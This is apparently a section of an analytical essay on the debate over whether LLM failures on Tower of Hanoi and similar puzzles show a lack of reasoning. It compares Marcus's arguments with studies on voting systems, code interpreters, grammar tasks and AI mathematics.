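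In the checkers puzzle, the model had to write out the board after its move. In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Numbering the checkers, as the Hanoi prompt numbers the disks, might prevent this, but Pushkin and Abbé left that for later work. Miscounting a row of letters hardly seems like a failure to understand the puzzle. The Hanoi errors are harder to excuse, because o4-mini mostly chose the wrong move even with the method in its prompt.

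Pushkin and Abbé address this by looking ahead. When the first votes disagree, the system asks the model for the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. This helps because a model can often get a hard step right in the middle of a sequence even if it gets that step wrong at the beginning. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates over 50 runs.

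| Checkers a side | Moves | Voting alone | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The results for voting alone are the best evidence for Marcus's answer to the fourth rebuttal. Anyone who had tested the system with 14 and 16 checkers a side would have expected it to work with 15, but it never did. No formula with a constant p produces this pattern.

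Look-ahead gets rid of the pattern but uses a lot of tokens. With 17 checkers a side, the first votes agreed on a wrong board so often that the original settings would have given a success rate near zero, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes from 17 to 70. Each solution then took an estimated 43.5 million tokens, or about 135,000 per move, which is twice what the Apple team allowed for a whole puzzle.

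### Who keeps count?

In both systems, an ordinary program runs the outer loop. It calls the model, stores the position, counts the votes and stops after a fixed number of moves, so the model never has to track its progress.

Marcus can fairly say that the LLM did not do this alone and that the reliability comes from code, as a supporter of neurosymbolic AI would expect. But the loop contributes very little knowledge. It cannot choose a Hanoi move, and it could run a different task with a different prompt. The model chooses every move, and has to choose correctly from positions deep inside a 20-disk solution. It is unlikely to have memorised all these positions.

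Meyerson and colleagues' result provides strong evidence that LLMs can execute a long plan with help, but almost none about whether they can make one. People decided what would count as a step, and Pushkin and Abbé also supplied the winning strategy. Meyerson and colleagues take the division into steps as given and say that finding a good one automatically is an open question.

### Newer models on the old puzzles

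*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles of increasing difficulty, including three of Apple's. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro.

All six models solved the Tower of Hanoi at the first two levels. At level 4, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, and GPT-5 Pro failed. In Checker Jumping, several models already failed at level 2. GPT-5 Pro lasted longer than the rest, but according to the study, every model failed by levels 5 and 6. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable, while the other models often failed from level 2 onwards.

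Across all nine puzzles, GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%, well ahead of Claude 3.7. Newer models do better, as predicted in the fourth rebuttal. But the best model overall failed at a level of Tower of Hanoi that the weaker DeepSeek V3.2 could solve, the sort of surprise Marcus warned about.

Utsho and colleagues do not say how many disks, checkers or pairs each level has, so these results are hard to compare with Apple's, and readers can't check that all the River Crossing puzzles have solutions. The researchers also use "collapse" for a response with no complete, readable answer within the token budget, which they did not raise for harder puzzles. Some of the collapses may be due to output limits.

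They propose that if models were really following an algorithm, "performance should degrade gradually", and that an abrupt collapse would indicate pattern matching. But in describing the Tower of Hanoi, they give the formula for accumulating errors and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so a model that follows the right algorithm with a small, steady error rate would fail their test.

None of these comparisons isolates size, since the newer models also differ in their training. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, but with tiny models, in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*. They trained two old networks, T5 with 60 million parameters and GPT-2 with 124 million, on Apple's four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7, then tested them at sizes 8 to 10. T5 solved 81% of the larger Blocks World puzzles and GPT-2 solved none, although GPT-2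 is twice as big. The researchers credit T5's design, which lets it take in the goal while it reads the current position. Neither network solved a Hanoi tower of more than one disk or any River Crossing puzzle.

Results from networks this small can't settle an argument about GPT-5. But Mannem and colleagues knew which puzzle sizes their networks had been trained on, whereas the Apple team didn't know this about the models it tested. On one of the four puzzles, a network generalised to larger sizes.

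The newest models tested in these studies are Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 had the winning strategy and an outer loop to help it. None of the studies tested GPT-5.5 or later models, in which Bubeck claims the problem is gone.

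## Code, human limits and what counts as reasoning

The first, fifth and sixth rebuttals accept that the models failed but dispute what the failures mean. The first is that humans also have trouble with complex problems and heavy memory demands. If people can reason and still can't write out hundreds of moves without a mistake, the same failure in a model doesn't show that it can't reason.

Marcus agrees that people make errors but expects more of machines. Cars have more stamina than we do, calculators don't make arithmetic errors, and ordinary programs solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. He also complains of a "bait and switch", in which people promise AGI that will revolutionise the world and then ask for credit because humans make errors too.

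This is a fair complaint about the promises, but it shifts the argument from reasoning to reliability. Nobody thinks a calculator reasons, even though it never gets a sum wrong, and good mathematicians often make mistakes in arithmetic.

Lawrence Chan admits that he almost certainly couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi by hand, and says he would write a program instead. He concedes that AGI as Marcus imagines it requires flawless execution. But people have a general intelligence that doesn't require it, and that lets them come up with new ideas, persuade customers, or notice that a program would do a job better than they would. Chan wants to know whether LLMs could become superhuman in that sense. He and Marcus mean different things by AGI, so no Tower of Hanoi result can settle their disagreement.

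Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) criticise the Apple team in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* for testing no people. Human limits are a plausible excuse for models that fail Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but a poor one for models that fail a traditional puzzle like River Crossing with three pairs.

### Fifteen disks in a few lines of code

The fifth rebuttal is that the models can solve the puzzles by writing code. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but gives no accuracy figures and admits that he ran too few trials for good statistics. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

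The program is short because it calls itself, applying the same instructions to the smaller tower above the largest disk. The number of disks is an input, so the same program works for three disks or 15, which makes Lawsen's test easier than it sounds. Writing it is also a standard exercise for beginners, which must have appeared many times in the models' training data.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested two ordinary LLMs and their reasoning versions on all four of Apple's puzzles. In one condition, the models wrote a Python program and the researchers ran it. The table gives the number of successes in five runs. Without tools, all of these entries were zero.

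| Model | Hanoi, 13 disks | Checker Jumping, 3 a side | Blocks World, 13 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking (reasoning) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In another condition, the models wrote the method as code but had to work through it themselves. All four failed the Tower of Hanoi with nine or more disks, as they did without code. This fits the view that they had the method but could not execute it.

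The other results need more caution. Three checkers a side can stand in only 140 arrangements, so a simple program that tries every move would solve the puzzle at once. If the models failed, either they wrote surprisingly bad programs or something went wrong in the set-up or marking. Song and colleagues report that R1, using code, solved River Crossing in four runs out of five at every size up to 13 pairs. They say they kept Apple's three-seat boat, which can't get more than five pairs across. So either they used a bigger boat or they marked wrong answers as correct.

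Khan and colleagues provide a more interesting case, though their evidence is a few logged conversations. They gave GPT-4o (an ordinary LLM) and o4-mini (a reasoning model) a Python interpreter. Both solved River Crossing with up to five pairs by having a program search the possible crossings. With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, that search is too large. GPT-4o made up a plausible rule, ran it, and gave an invalid answer without noticing. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model simulated it, found the failure, and switched to ferrying the pairs across one at a time.

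That method is easy, but o4-mini tested its own plan and replaced it, which is more than looking up a finished program. Without the interpreter, the model failed at five pairs and three seats, and sometimes labelled solvable puzzles "logically impossible".

### Marcus's two answers

The fifth rebuttal is that the models can solve the puzzles with code. Marcus calls this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic and the models need it to solve the puzzles reliably. He also replies that the Apple team wanted to see how models explore a problem unaided, not how well they use code retrieved from the web. He compares the models to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand when software can do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands.

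Shojaee and colleagues use the same example in their new appendix and add John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. They think tools raise a model's scores without improving its reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It found that access to a code interpreter raised accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that the models often relied too heavily on its output and reasoned less thoroughly. Their reasoning also became less coherent the more often they called the interpreter.

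The student example doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi very well. Solving an integral takes a few steps, and choosing them takes some understanding, whereas writing out 255 moves by a fixed rule mostly takes patience. To find out whether a student understood the puzzle, a teacher would ask for the method and perhaps a small case, and a student who could write a correct program from scratch would deserve full marks.

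Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. The prediction this implies has done badly. Even Marcus wrote in 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seemed "genuinely impressive", though it "still can't be trusted".

Marcus can consistently hold that an LLM doesn't understand the Tower of Hanoi and that an LLM with an interpreter is a better system. But his two answers conflict over how much the LLM contributes. If it only retrieves programs from the web, the combined system can solve only problems that somebody has already programmed, which isn't much of a win. For the combination to be a huge win, the LLM must be able to write correct programs for new problems, because the interpreter only runs the programs it is given.

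Marcus has since relied more on the neurosymbolic answer. In April 2026 he argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He pointed out that its core is largely an IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He also counts code interpreters and the mathematics system AlphaProof as neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. If the field is this broad, nearly every AI product that can run code vindicates Marcus, and his case against LLMs applies only to models that can't run code.

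His claim about what makes Claude Code better is also hard to accept without a test that changes the model but keeps the surrounding program the same. Song and colleagues' Blocks World results are a small test of this kind. All four models had the same interpreter, but the reasoning models succeeded every time and the ordinary ones rarely did. The symbolic interpreter helped, but how much depended on the neural network using it.

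Another piece of evidence Marcus cites is weaker than he suggests. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, written in spring 2026, he says a robotics study from Tufts University vindicates the Apple paper. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues tested a hybrid system with a symbolic planner against two neural networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. On a three-block Tower of Hanoi, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better network 34%. With four blocks, the hybrid managed 78% and the networks never finished. Marcus writes that the networks worked fine on small versions, but even the better one failed most of the time on three blocks. Claude 3.7 nearly always solved five disks, so the robots' difficulties are probably of a different kind. Marcus does acknowledge that the hybrid was purpose-built and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea".

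### How to tell retrieval from understanding

The obvious test is to change the rules, for example by banning moves directly between the left and right pegs. N disks then need 3^N − 1 moves, so three disks take 26 moves instead of seven. A model that retrieves the standard program and runs it on three disks will break the new rule on its first move.

This variant is also in textbooks, so a better test would generate a puzzle's rules at random and ask for a program that solves it at any size. A model that passed could not have copied the whole solution. It might have assembled the program from familiar pieces, but human programmers do that too. Shojaee and colleagues should accept such a test, because they concede that tool use becomes valuable when no known program solves the problem and the model has to develop one.

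### Grammars and sales calls

The sixth rebuttal is that the paper has only four examples, at least one of them imperfect. Marcus replies that the puzzle results fit with dozens of earlier papers and cites two new studies in support.

One is *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from Tal Linzen's group at New York University. It gave models a grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce a particular string. It used 200 randomly generated grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70%, and on the largest grammars every model scored close to what guessing would get.

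This experiment is good support for the Apple result, and in some ways better than Apple's own. The answer is a single word, so it always fits within the output limit, and nobody could have put these particular grammars in the training data. As the strings got longer, the length of the models' working peaked at about a tenth of the token limit and then fell. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the responses of the GPT-4.1 models, whose working is visible. The classifications showed a shift from applying the rules to guessing from superficial features, which the researchers call "quiet quitting".

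The models were bound to fail on the largest cases, because standard methods take a number of steps proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, or about 60 million for 500 rules and 50 symbols. But accuracy was already falling quickly at somewhere between five and 15 symbols. The study also shows that models often know a valid method and use it on small cases, which supports Chan's view of the Tower of Hanoi as much as Marcus's.

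The second study is a poor fit. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) tested models on sales and customer-service tasks in a simulated company. Marcus cites the best score in conversations with several turns, 35%, and says these "presumably would require reasoning and algorithmic precision". But the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54% on the same tasks when it got all the information at once. In the conversations, simulated customers gave out information bit by bit, and the model had to ask for the rest. In nine of the 20 failures the researchers examined, the model had not collected everything it needed.

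The tasks closest to running an algorithm required following a fixed business process. When given all the information, Gemini got at least 83% of these right. Reasoning models also did much better than ordinary ones. The study gives businesses good reason not to trust these agents with customers, but it has little to do with the Apple result.

Marcus also predicted "scores of papers reinforcing the Apple results", and such papers have continued to appear. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, leading models become unreliable on exact step-by-step tasks after roughly 19 to 31 steps and should hand such work to tools. This supports Marcus's claim that models fail at these tasks, but also his critics' view that they should use tools for them.

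But this was a safe prediction, because any system with a limited budget will fail if a researcher keeps making the problem bigger, and each new task can produce another paper. The number of papers matters less than whether the failures carry over to work people want done.

### From the Tower of Hanoi to harder problems

Marcus thinks the puzzle results do carry over to real-world problems. He asks why anyone would expect an LLM that can't reliably execute something as basic as the Tower of Hanoi to get military strategy or molecular biology right. He adds that the Apple team set tasks far easier than many in the real world.

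The argument depends on the assumption that what is easy for a simple program is also easy for an LLM, and results in mathematics from 2026 are strong reasons to doubt this. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Knuth called this a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Two months later, a model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem.

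Marcus could reply that some AI mathematics relies partly on symbolic tools. AlphaProof, one of his examples, writes its proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. But a proof checker only verifies proofs, and in AlphaProof a neural network proposes the steps.

The AI solutions to Knuth's problem and the unit distance problem make the Tower of Hanoi look like a bad proxy for difficulty. The puzzle requires many easy steps without a mistake, while a hard proof may depend on one new idea, and a model working on a proof can discard its failed attempts. The solutions came from newer models than the ones Apple tested, so they don't prove that a model can fail at eight disks and still do original mathematics.

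Marcus's argument about trust is stronger. As he wrote in spring 2026, Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes, and even a friend of his who is enthusiastic about it thinks it is best treated as a tool, not a complete solution. Chan, who rejects the argument from the Tower of Hanoi, admitted in 2025 that he had to check research by o3 and Claude Opus 4 because they sometimes got the contents of a citation wrong. Marcus's example of military strategy fits in one respect, because no program can check a battle plan in advance the way Lean checks a proof.

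Simon Willison cares about whether LLMs are useful, not whether they lead to AGI. He is content to work with tools that have known limits, and finds reasoning models "even more interesting" when they can use tools themselves. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a solution is credited to the LLM or the interpreter.

### Three meanings of "reasoning"

Some of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. The Apple team says it wants to assess understanding, exploration and execution, but the Hanoi results mainly measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure exactly and without help. Marcus relies on this sense of reasoning when he says LLMs can't be trusted to run algorithms. It is odd to call this reasoning, since a ten-line program carries out the same procedure perfectly.

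Lawsen, Chan, and Khan and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean finding a method that solves the problem. A Hanoi program is weak evidence of this, because the model may have memorised it, and solving an open problem is much better evidence. Marcus moves towards this definition when he discusses code and asks whether LLMs "conceptually understand Hanoi". Under it, Claude's failure with three pairs in River Crossing is more awkward for his critics, because the length of the solution can't explain it.

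Subbarao Kambhampati raises a separate question about whether the thinking trace reflects how the model gets its answer. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus cites Kambhampati's warning that people treat traces too much like human thought, and his finding that a trace can look correct when the final answer is wrong. A model could find new methods and execute them perfectly while writing a trace that does not reflect how it did so.

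The Apple paper is awkward support for this critique, because part of its analysis uses the traces as evidence of how the model reasons. The Apple team treats a shorter trace as less reasoning, and wrong attempts after a correct one as "overthinking". If traces are a poor guide to what the model is doing, both interpretations are doubtful. Petty and colleagues consider the risk of misleading traces low in their own experiment, because such traces mostly appear when the training or the prompt encourages them. Apple's accuracy figures don't depend on the traces, since the simulators checked only the final list of moves.
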